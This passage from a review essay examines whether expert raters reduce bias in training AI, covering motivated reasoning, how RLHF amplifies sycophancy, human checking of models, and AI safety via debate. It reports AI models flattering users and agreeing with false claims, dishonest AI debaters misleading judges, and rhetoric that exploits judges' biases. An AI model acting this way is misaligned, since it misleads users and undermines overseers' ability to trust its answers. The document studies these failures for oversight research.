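The partisan gap may also have less to do with motives than it seems. Liberals and conservatives differ in what they already believe about guns as well as in what they want to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the original result could have arisen because people who reason well rely more on their prior beliefs, whether or not those beliefs matter to their group. Different prior beliefs can lead people to respond to the same evidence in opposite ways even if they don't care what the answer is.

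Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is an 80% chance that a gun ban reduces crime and a 20% chance that it raises crime. They read a study that concludes the ban raises crime. A reliable study always reports the true effect, and an unreliable one is right half the time. Ana has worked with the research group and thinks there is a 90% chance that the study is reliable. Ben has seen many weak studies of this kind and puts the chance at 20%.

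If r is the chance that the study is reliable, the chance that it reports the true effect is

q = r + (1 − r) / 2

This is 95% for Ana and 60% for Ben. If p is the earlier belief that the ban reduces crime, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the new belief after the study reports the opposite:

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
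| Ban reduces crime, before reading the study | 80% | 80% |
| Ban reduces crime, after reading it | 17% | 73% |
| Study is reliable, before reading it | 90% | 20% |
| Study is reliable, after reading it | 78% | 9% |

Ana changes her mind and Ben doesn't, although both have reasoned correctly from their assumptions. Both also trust the study less than before because its conclusion surprised them. Ben now gives it a 9% chance of being reliable, down from 20%. If it had reached the conclusion he expected, he would have raised that chance to 29%. An observer who saw this difference might accuse him of motivated reasoning, but a specialist who knows how often studies in their field fail could behave like Ben for good reasons.

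This defence works less well for the table experiments. Gustafsson's team point out that participants had to say what the data showed, not whether the conclusion was true. A person can doubt a study and still report its results correctly, so it is a mistake to let prior beliefs determine the reading, even if those beliefs are reasonable. Raters have a different task, since they must decide whether an AI answer is true.

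In Maguire's experiment, prior beliefs overrode data even on a question with no obvious political stakes. One table compared how common a dry cough was among COVID-19 and influenza patients. When the data showed that it was more common with COVID-19, 84% of participants answered correctly. When the data showed the reverse, 91% answered incorrectly. Most people apparently thought they already knew the answer. Maguire and colleagues suggest that participants relied on existing beliefs because it took less effort, though they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

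Maguire's team quotes Kahan's reply to the argument from prior beliefs. He says that a correlation between what people already believed and how they read new evidence does not show that the earlier belief caused the reading, because a wish to agree with one's group could have caused both. Gustafsson's team adds that people may have formed their beliefs by choosing news sources that suited them, in which case motives would indirectly affect how they read the evidence.

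Stagnaro's team tried to separate the influence of prior beliefs from that of political identity by measuring what participants already believed about each policy's effects. People were 6.1 points more accurate when the correct answer matched those beliefs. After controlling for beliefs, they were still 8.1 points more accurate when the answer suited their political identity. Numeracy did not significantly change either effect. Prior beliefs therefore explain little of the partisan gap in this sample, and the results did not support Tappin's suggestion that more numerate people rely on them more. However, survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the 8.1 points could still reflect prior beliefs that the questions missed.

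In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) raise a different problem. Kahan's explanation is that numerate partisans did well when the correct answer was welcome because an unwelcome first impression prompted them to calculate the ratios. The calculation was ordinary, correct arithmetic. Their politics gave them a reason to do it but did not distort it, so Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that this is motivation to reason, not motivated reasoning.

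They also think the explanation is incomplete. Numerate people often did the calculation for the skin cream data, which didn't threaten their identity, so the absence of a threat can't explain why they skipped it when the gun data seemed to support their views. They may have feared finding something they wouldn't like. If so, their bias would lie in deciding when to stop looking, which better arithmetic wouldn't help with. Whatever philosophers call this, the practical result for a developer would be that an evaluator who stops too early approves the wrong answer.

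### Fewer errors, but still one-sided

The evidence no longer supports the claim that numeracy generally makes people more politically biased. In most of these experiments, numerate people read the data more accurately, and Stagnaro's team found that this held even when they disliked the result. But the partisan gap in that experiment did not shrink with numeracy, so numerate people were still more likely to make a mistake when the correct answer was unwelcome.

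If skilled and unskilled raters have the same gap in error rates between welcome and unwelcome answers, that gap makes up a larger share of the skilled rater's errors. Suppose an unskilled rater misjudges 45% of cases where the correct answer is welcome and 54% where it is unwelcome, while a skilled rater misjudges 15% and 24%. With equal numbers of each kind of case, 55% of the unskilled rater's errors favour their own side, compared with 62% of the skilled rater's. The skilled rater is much more accurate, but their errors are more one-sided and would push a model trained on their ratings more consistently towards their side.

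These experiments tested arithmetic on small tables, so they don't show whether knowledge of a subject amplifies bias, as it seemed to among Taber and Lodge's politically knowledgeable students.

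## Do skilled raters reward agreeable but wrong answers?

People who rate AI answers seldom have a table of crime figures to work through, but they may still favour an answer because it is agreeable. It may agree with what the user said, which can make it seem kinder or more helpful, or with what the rater already believes. Research on motivated reasoning is about the rater's beliefs, while most research on sycophancy is about the user's. The two kinds of agreement are the same when the rater shares the user's belief or wrote the question.

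According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that five leading AI assistants gave sycophantic answers in a range of writing tasks, and that human preference data tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that answers matching the user's beliefs were still more likely to be preferred after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. But most of the early evidence was observational, so it was unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings and how much from the training that followed.

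### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Shapira and colleagues worked out how the two combine. Suppose a user says something false, and the model can either agree or correct them. If raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability p, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model scores it higher than the correction by ln(p / (1 − p)), which is negative if p is below one half. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training then multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

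(p / (1 − p))^β

where β is the strength of the training. A developer who relaxes the penalty for straying from the starting model raises β. The table applies this formula to an invented model that agrees with 20% of false statements before training.

| Raters prefer the agreeing answer | Agrees after training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 14% | 3% | under 1% |
| 45% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
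| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

Raters who lean only slightly towards agreement can therefore produce a very sycophantic model. Expertise could help a great deal even if it only lowered raters' preference for agreement from 55% to 45%. The starting model also matters. If it agreed with 1% of false statements, training with raters who have a 55% preference would raise that to less than 3% at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is confident in its own knowledge.

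Even if experts catch the worst errors, training on their preferences may still make a model agree more often. In a hypothetical case, nine in ten of the model's agreeing answers are subtle, and experts prefer them to the correction 55% of the time. The tenth is crude flattery, which experts prefer only 5% of the time. On average, agreeing answers score below the correction, and very light training makes the model agree slightly less. But stronger training (β = 5) raises agreement from 20% to 38%, because the model stops producing crude flattery and produces more of the subtle kind. Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals are possible in general, because a few strong rejections can lower the average score of agreeing answers, while strong training depends more on the highest-scoring ones.

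To test how often reward models favour agreement, researchers took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a mistaken guess at the answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated more answers to these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, it was more often sycophantic, while on the other prompts it was less often so.

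This experiment tested reward models, not people, so it can't show why raters might favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. Raters may like an answer that supports the user even if they think the user is wrong, or they may share the user's mistake and reward an answer that confirms it. They conjecture that if the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answers. If they are right, domain expertise should reduce sycophancy about mistakes that experts don't make, but not about mistakes common in their profession.

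### How much raters favour agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study of ratings, found a weaker preference for agreeable answers than this history might suggest. It examined three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had asked the question. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment has raters in five countries. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). The table shows how the preferred answer compared with the rejected one.

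| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. These figures can't be used directly in the formula above because they include many cases where the user was right and the model should have agreed. In Chatbot Arena, for example, when the user made a valid factual claim, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 14.2 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one.

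The results for false claims are more relevant, and they differ across the datasets. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The datasets have different raters, instructions and questions, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. But the results show that human raters don't always reward flattery, and that a developer may be able to reduce it by changing who rates and what they are asked to do. The study did not single out domain experts, so it doesn't show whether hiring them would help.

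Written criteria can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write a rubric for each. The request did not mention agreement, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then trained copies of a small model with an AI judge that applied a rubric for either one of the values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained for the opposites. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. An expert who writes a rubric that rewards empathy could make the same mistake, although the experiment didn't test rubrics written by people.

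The claim that skilled reasoners defend their beliefs is more worrying if a model can identify those beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 14 models and invented users. Adding a one-paragraph user profile before a question designed for that user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference. Models can therefore adapt their answers to the user, at least when given a profile.

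The user's manner had a larger effect than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when users seemed closed to disagreement and in 14.0% when they seemed open to it. An expert who firmly states a professional opinion in a prompt may therefore get more agreement than a novice who asks tentatively. This matters less for raters who only read answers to other people's questions.

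### Checking a model that is usually right

Evaluators also have to decide whether a single answer from a generally reliable model is wrong. Even those with no opinion about the subject may expect the model to be right, which makes confirmation bias possible. Recchia and colleagues tested people in this position in two studies.

The first study involved 192 people recruited online. Each answered four difficult two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. An early OpenAI chat model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and the participants knew that it was right most of the time. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct, questioned the model, and then gave new estimates. They spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up.

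| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants afterwards | 71% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The model helped participants a great deal, but they would have done even better by copying its answer every time. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the model's errors they caught. The model had answered one of each participant's questions wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants got that question right. This implies that participants accepted about 62% of the model's wrong answers, compared with about 82% of its right ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d') was only about 0.6, and the response bias (c) of about −0.6 indicates a strong tendency to accept the model's answers.

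Even these figures overstate how well the participants did. In 20 of the 72 successful conversations, the model switched to supporting the correct answer. Four other participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and six learned nothing useful from the model. One person looked up the answer against the rules, and one already knew it. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its responses, or did both. This takes skill at questioning more than knowledge of the subject. As Recchia and colleagues point out, it would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deception.

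Half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each of the two answers before they questioned the model. This made them less deferential. Their log-odds for the model's answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), rose by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 in the other group. Someone who started out 53% sure that the model was right would end at about 77% with the smaller increase and about 85% with the larger one. Participants who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong.

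Participants who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. The arguments made people's stated probabilities less accurate, because the other group usually trusted the model, which was usually right. A developer looking for errors might accept that loss of accuracy. But Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis of cases where the model was wrong, so the benefit in those cases needs confirmation.

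Numeracy made little difference. More numerate participants were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), as were those who did better on a test of formal logic (0.15). Scores on a logic puzzle and on a test of whether people check their first impressions did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Numeracy did not predict any of the outcomes in fuller statistical models that accounted for the topic and other differences. This is weak evidence that numeracy is irrelevant, because each person answered only four questions and the fuller models of accuracy failed to produce usable estimates. But the results don't support the idea that numerate people are easier to mislead.

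### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Evaluators might do better with more time and the chance to look things up. Recchia and colleagues tried this in their second study, giving 106 British freelancers 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. Participants read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

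The list didn't help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and neither group did better than the model alone. The list may have been too poor to help, since subject experts thought only about 40% of its questions would point a non-expert in a productive direction.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that people grew surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Most wrong answers contain many true statements. A rater who checks an AI answer about a contract may confirm that the cited statute exists and is quoted accurately, and feel reassured, even though the statute doesn't apply to this kind of contract. The 39 participants in the second wave also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they could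 earn $15 for each of 45 questions they answered correctly.

Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they were right 73% of the time too. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen it, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, this could be chance, but it suggests that seeing the model's answer may have lowered the best researchers' scores and raised the worst researchers' scores.

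The second study also asked participants whether they had medical or legal experience, which did not significantly predict their results. However, the test was poorly suited to detecting a benefit from domain expertise, because it recorded experience only as yes or no and estimated its effect across all the questions together. A nurse's advantage on questions about surgery would have been diluted by questions about contracts and Lojban, where nursing experience doesn't help.

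### Knowing what the model does not

Earlier work was more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. If so, non-expert evaluators might be able to oversee a model that knew more than they did.

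Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for part of this success. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, and a repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. This suggests that many successful participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can work without skill at judging the model's arguments, as long as participants know some things the model does not.

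Evaluators who use their own knowledge where they have it and accept the model's answer elsewhere add less accuracy as models improve. Suppose an evaluator knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is equally accurate on those questions and the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time, the two together are right on 80% of the questions, a gain of five points over the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, they are right on 96%, a gain of one point. The gain could disappear if the model learns what the evaluator knows.

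In the reanalysis, long conversations could be associated with wrong answers without causing them, because people probably ask more when a question is hard or the model's first reply seems doubtful. The strategy does not readily explain why participants also beat the model on questions about long passages, where people and models may have different strengths. In Recchia's first study, which used subjects that few participants knew, short conversations were not associated with better results. But participants in that study had little knowledge to add, and they did slightly worse than the model.

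This gives developers a reason to hire domain experts, though the benefit may not last. Even the volunteers in Recchia's study who did best on good tests of reasoning were no substitute for domain experts.

### Experts and crowd workers as raters

A direct comparison would give experts and crowd workers the same AI answers and count how many errors each group approved. Most available studies instead measure how much raters agree with one another, usually on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

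Crowd workers' judgments often agree poorly with other people's. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 answers from AI assistants, and each worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the workers' average, at 0.58. In the disagreements they examined, the researchers tended to side with o3 over the workers, who they suspected lacked domain knowledge or time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in the labelling of texts from 14 research papers, where agreement with human coders averaged 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for language models.

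Experts can agree with each other much more than crowd workers do, but not on every task. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two raters with clinical training judged AI answers to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement was 0.80 on how soothing the answers were and 0.69 on how well the answers reframed the problem, though both estimates have wide margins of error. Domain experts in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) agreed only moderately when they compared AI replies with real ones from particular communities. They judged relevance and authentic tone, which leave more room for personal opinion. These tasks differ too much from the crowd workers' tasks for the scores to show how much expertise improves agreement.

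Agreement among raters is also a poor guide to whether they reward sycophancy. A shared taste for agreeable answers would raise the agreement score, and it would not cancel out in a large set of ratings, whereas crowd workers' careless mistakes partly would.

Some familiarity with a subject does not seem to be enough to catch well-written errors. In a Radboud University study reported in November 2026, people who had passed a quiz on the topic mostly missed fluent errors. However, a quiz can test basic knowledge without covering the details a specialist may need to notice an error. Tone can also make ordinary users less careful. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Neither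 result shows whether professionals would do better.

The dermatology study comes closest to a direct comparison, finding that medical students relied on the AI system more than physicians did. However, the system's errors were unrelated to what participants already believed, so the study did not test whether either group favours wrong answers that agree with them. None of these studies also compared how strongly experts and crowd workers favour long or confident answers.

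These studies also did not test whether experts favour wrong answers that match their own professional views. To do so, researchers would need to record each expert's position on a disputed question before showing them any answers. They would also need wrong answers of similar quality on both sides, with errors clear enough for experts from both camps to recognise afterwards. For example, psychiatrists who favour medication and psychiatrists who favour talking therapy could each rate one answer that exaggerates the benefits of medication and one that exaggerates the benefits of therapy. If each group approved more errors on its own side, expertise would not have prevented the bias. Having laypeople rate the same answers would show whether the experts still approved fewer errors overall than laypeople did.

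## Do AI debates need expert judges?

A psychiatrist who rates a single AI answer has to find its errors alone, but a debate judge only has to recognise a real flaw when the opposing AI points it out. This may depend more on skill at judging arguments than on domain expertise. If so, ordinary people could supervise systems with far more knowledge than they have. Experiments since 2023 support this idea under some conditions, but very few of the judges were experts in the subject of the debate.

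### What the judge has to do

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of two AI systems debating whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska side has no answer. A judge who knows little about either place can now choose Bali without considering arguments that neither side made, because a skilled opponent would have raised a better objection if there were one. This inference fails if the opponent isn't skilled.

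In theory, a judge of modest ability can use debate to supervise answers to very hard problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, but no faster than some fixed power of it, debate can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the theory assumes the judge checks the transcript correctly, and human judges make mistakes.

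A simple model shows which mistakes matter. Suppose each debater raises one objection to the other's case, and only the honest debater's objection is sound. The judge accepts a sound objection with probability h and an unsound one with probability f. If the judge accepts only one objection, the debater who raised it wins. If the judge accepts both or neither, the judge guesses. Assuming the judge's two reactions are independent, the honest debater wins with probability

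1/2 + (h − f) / 2

A judge who accepts 80% of sound objections and 40% of unsound ones picks the right side 70% of the time, even with no idea of the answer beforehand. A domain expert should accept more of the sound objections and fewer of the unsound ones. But if debaters learn to raise unsound objections that the judge also accepts 80% of the time, the judge does no better than a coin toss. If the unsound objections become even more convincing, the judge rewards the dishonest debater more often than the honest one.

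### Looking for good judges

Irving and Askell also expect debate to work only for judges above some threshold of ability, because they think it amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. Good judges can follow arguments they could never have produced, and will correct a bias when an honest debater points it out. A judge with strong confirmation bias may welcome misleading evidence and reject any explanation of why it is misleading, so debaters would win by exploiting the bias. Irving and Askell describe the threshold as an intuition, and add that even strong judges might fall short on many questions.

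Theory can't establish which side of the threshold people are on, so Irving and Askell called on social scientists to find out by experiment. Because AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, the two proposed that people play the debaters, on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not.

Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges" for debates, much as the Good Judgment Project identified "superforecasters". In that project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs forecast world events better than their peers and many professionals. These superforecasters stayed accurate for years and improved with practice. Even brief training in probability helped ordinary forecasters for a year or more. To select superjudges, researchers could compare candidates' verdicts with those of other judges, of people with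 more time to think, or of known experts. Training might include practice, peer review and argument mapping, which means drawing a diagram of how an argument's claims support each other.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" warns that domain expertise may be quite different from what makes a good judge. It notes evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Expertise in one field often doesn't carry over to another, but skill at evaluating arguments might. If it does, a developer could use the same judges in many fields, including on questions that no human expert can answer.

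Judges still need to know enough to understand the question. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which the lay judge misunderstood what the debaters were arguing about and believed the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. In a second debate, on quantum computing, a judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the liar.

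### Judges who had not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with human debaters and found a clear benefit. Earlier experiments, in which debaters had only one or two turns, had found none. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

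The 19 participants served as both judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six were on the research team, so most had practice judging arguments. But none could have domain expertise, because the stories were fictional and the judges hadn't read them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions with AI debaters. They recruited 30 judges through an annotation platform, trained them and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and how good their explanations were. This filter doesn't use the correct answers, so a developer could apply it to questions that nobody can answer. But it may favour judges who make the same mistakes as the other judges.

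The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in debate and in standard consultancy.

| Judges and debaters | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael: human judges, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Michael: human judges, GPT-4 debaters | 78% | 80% |
| Khan: human judges, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | 88% | 78% |
| Khan: AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | 76% | 54% |

Having an opponent cut the rate at which dishonest humans misled Michael's judges from 40% in consultancies to 16% in debates. Khan's judges chose correctly about 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. People who could read the whole story answered 89% of a similar set of questions correctly, so debate made up for most of what the judges didn't know.

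Michael's judges differed in skill. The best two decided a combined 36 human debates without a mistake, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this was luck, which the paper separates from skill with a statistical model. The model implies that a judge one standard deviation above the average in skill would be right about 90% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below it about 79%. The experiment had no group of novices, so it can't show whether debating experience accounts for the difference.

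The researchers also examined the human debates that judges got wrong, each of which could have more than one problem. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited the judge's mistaken intuition, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could expose a lie. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8%. Practice might reduce inattention and impatience, but an experiment with fictional stories can't show the mistakes judges make because they don't know a field.

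Skill at questioning mattered less in Khan's debates than when Recchia's volunteers cross-examined a single model. Khan's judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, perhaps because the debaters were already challenging each other's weak claims. More capable AI judges did better however strong the debaters were, so general reasoning ability seems to help.

Khan's results also complicate the argument that a model with many wrong arguments to choose from will eventually find one that works. The researchers made some AI debaters more persuasive, for example by having them write several drafts and use the one another model judged most convincing. With a single consultant and no opponent, this made AI judges less accurate, which fits the argument. In debates, it made the judges more accurate, because the honest side gained more from it than the dishonest side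 did.

This advantage for the truth may depend on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell. The debaters were also models trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at deceiving judges.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael's judges began with no strong view on the question, which is rarely true of professionals in their own field. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who did have opinions for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They chose 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges first decided whether claims about the disease were true. They then either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single GPT-4o consultant, and gave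 a final verdict. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues report a 15.2-point advantage for debate among mainstream judges, but that figure compares final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. About half of the gap exists because consultancy made these judges less accurate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions.

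Consultancy reduced accuracy only among judges whose beliefs matched the scientific consensus. This may be because they started with more right answers to lose, although they were only 4 points ahead of the sceptics. Readers can also calculate from the paper's figures how often each group ended up agreeing with the consultant.

| Judges | Agreed with a right consultant | Agreed with a wrong consultant |
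|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% |

Mainstream judges were more willing than sceptics to accept what the consultant said (c was about −0.8, compared with −0.5) and somewhat worse at telling when it was right (d' was about 0.5, compared with 0.8). Their higher starting accuracy doesn't explain the decline, because about 65% of their final answers would have been right, instead of 56%, if they had changed their minds as often as sceptics with the same first answer and the same kind of consultant.

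This doesn't mean that better-informed judges are easier to persuade. The mainstream judges were only slightly more accurate at the start, so agreeing with the scientific consensus was a poor measure of how much they knew about these claims. People who accept official health advice may also be more likely to trust a confident source that cites research, while sceptics may distrust it even when it is right. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance, since Rahman and colleagues did not find a statistically significant effect of judges' beliefs on debate's advantage over consultancy (p = 0.13).

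*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found that debate made non-experts more accurate and consultancy did not. Neither experiment recruited specialists, whose opinions about their own field may be harder to change.

### Debaters who use rhetoric

Debaters in all of these experiments could argue however they liked within the rules. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side deliberately uses rhetoric that exploits judges' biases. They generated 68 debates from four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers had suspected. Each side presented facts that suited its case, made an argument and then gave a rebuttal. The debaters could not invent evidence,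 and the judges never saw the original story.

In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which meant building its later arguments around the facts it had already presented
- verbosity, which meant using more words and adding a further supporting reason
- fallacies, such as a hasty generalisation or a false choice between two options
- jargon, which meant using legal or technical language that added nothing to the argument

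The side accusing the culprit used each technique as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect. This let the researchers separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. They recruited participants online, paid them $4.50 each and offered another 50 cents for a correct verdict. After exclusions, 369 participants remained, each of whom had judged one debate.

The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own. The table shows how the overall figure arises.

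| Which side used a technique | Judges who sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|
| Neither | 71% |
| First speaker | 67% |
| Second speaker | 50% |

The 8.6 points are half the difference between the bottom two rows. Compared with debates where neither side used a technique, rhetoric helped only the second speaker, but by a lot. However, only 72 people judged those plain debates, so the 71% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

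Judges chose the culprit only about 52% of the time, and did no better in the plain debates. The truth had almost no advantage even without rhetoric, so rhetoric could hardly reduce it. This may be because the researchers chose stories whose evidence allowed competing interpretations. Unlike Michael's judges, these judges also couldn't ask questions or continue the debate. The experiment therefore shows that rhetoric can decide a close case, but not that it would overcome strong evidence.

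Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories rather than the speaking order. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that the second speaker had the advantage when the judge was an AI.

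### Whether experience helped judges resist rhetoric

Few judges could tell when a debater was using one of the techniques. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased arguing, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique.

People who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than others did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no more accurate, because that side was telling the truth half the time. A judge who distrusts rhetoric will reject some correct answers along with wrong ones. People were also asked about manipulation only after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

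The researchers asked participants about their experience of judging debates and taking part in them, and about their familiarity with detective puzzles and with the technique in the debate they read. None of the four predicted higher accuracy or reliably protected participants against rhetoric. People who said they knew detective puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they didn't. This difference was barely significant, and the researchers made many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

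Judges' confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right. Judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the manipulated debater. Khan's judges were much better at knowing when they were right. Verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

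These results are weak evidence about real experts. Participants rated their own experience, and people who read many detective novels may have no particular skill at weighing evidence. The sample came from an online platform and probably included few people who judge debates seriously. Overall accuracy was also close to chance, so participants showed little skill of any kind for the measures to detect.

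The estimates are also imprecise. On average, familiarity with a technique had no effect on how often people sided with the debater who used it. But that estimate appears to be for each point on the study's seven-point scale. If so, the margin of error is wide enough that going from the bottom of the scale to the top could more than halve the odds of siding with that debater, or more than double them.

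The evidence judges focus on may matter more than their experience. Among those who explained their verdict, people who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Much of this difference came from a story about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks pointed to the culprit. In that story, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In another story, about a missing quarterback, those who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Which clue matters depends on the case, and recognizing it is part of domain expertise.

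The 8.6 points come from manipulated debates that the researchers selected for persuasiveness, so they don't measure how far ordinary rhetoric sways people. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Training would also select for persuasive arguments, but it could run for much longer and use human verdicts directly, so a trained debater might have a larger effect.

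In debate training, both debaters would normally be copies of the same model and would learn the same rhetorical tricks. If rhetoric helps the truthful and dishonest sides equally, it makes the judge's verdicts noisier without favouring wrong answers. Rhetoric is more dangerous if some tricks work better for falsehoods. For example, a short, technical-sounding objection may be unsound but take a paragraph to answer.

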